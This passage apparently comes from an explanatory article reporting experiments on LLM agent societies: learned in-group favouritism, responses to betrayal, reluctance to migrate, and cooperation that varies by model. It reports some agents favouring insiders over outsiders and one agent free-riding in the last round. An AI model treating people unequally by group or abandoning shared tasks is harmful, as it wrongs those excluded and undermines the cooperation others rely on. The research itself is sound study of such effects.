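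Chen also replaced this experience with invented records. When the record showed everyone sharing equally, favouritism nearly disappeared. When it showed the agent's own group favouring the other group, all 15 models favoured outsiders too. The 11 more capable models also preferred a generous outsider to a stingy insider. These agents pick up favouritism from others as a norm, so it could spread or disappear like any other norm. In Choi and Bowles's model, by contrast, individuals inherit hostility to outsiders.

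The agents reacted to betrayal somewhat as people do. After two insiders persecuted an agent, its stated attachment to the group turned negative. A public reprimand of the two by the rest of the group did more to restore that attachment than an apology or repayment did.

The agents were more reluctant to move than Gürerk's players. When they could join a richer group for free, agents on eight models never did, and those on six others did so at most 10 per cent of the time. An invitation from the richest group attracted 93 per cent of GPT-4o agents but almost none on several newer models. Gürerk's players could expect to earn more by moving, whereas these agents already belonged to groups that had treated them well. Migration may therefore spread good norms slowly among agents that are loyal to group members who have been generous to them.

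### How much depends on the model

In most of these experiments, changing the model changed the result as much as changing the rules did. The same model can also behave differently in different games. GPT-4o became less cooperative in the donor game, but in *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM Societies*, 50 GPT-4o agents kept cooperating through 100 generations of repeated prisoner's dilemmas. Their cooperation was more or less stable depending on who played whom and whether their prompts were in English, French or Hindi.

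Some apparent cooperation by AI agents is just habit. Human groups in the disaster game reached the target half the time when the risk was 90 per cent and never when it was 10 per cent. By contrast, four of the five models that Huynh and colleagues tested contributed about the same at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when there was no risk and the money helped nobody. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5, in an otherwise neutral prompt, that only its own payoff mattered cut its contribution at zero risk from about 18 units to almost nothing.

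Cooperation among copies of one model can also fail when a different model joins the group. Groups of six Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents always reached the target, but groups that included one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games. The Gemini agents contributed exactly what was needed, and Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round. A clan of copied minds could likewise work well together for years and then fail the first time it had to rely on an outsider.

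Even fair treatment of outsiders may depend on which agents happen to start a society. Chen found that GPT-6 Astra split points equally in 590 of 592 choices after playing with its own copies. But after reading an invented record in which each group favoured itself, it gave insiders almost 6 points more than outsiders. Claude Opus 5.5 gave insiders less than 1 point more after reading the same kind of record, although it copied groups that were generous to outsiders.
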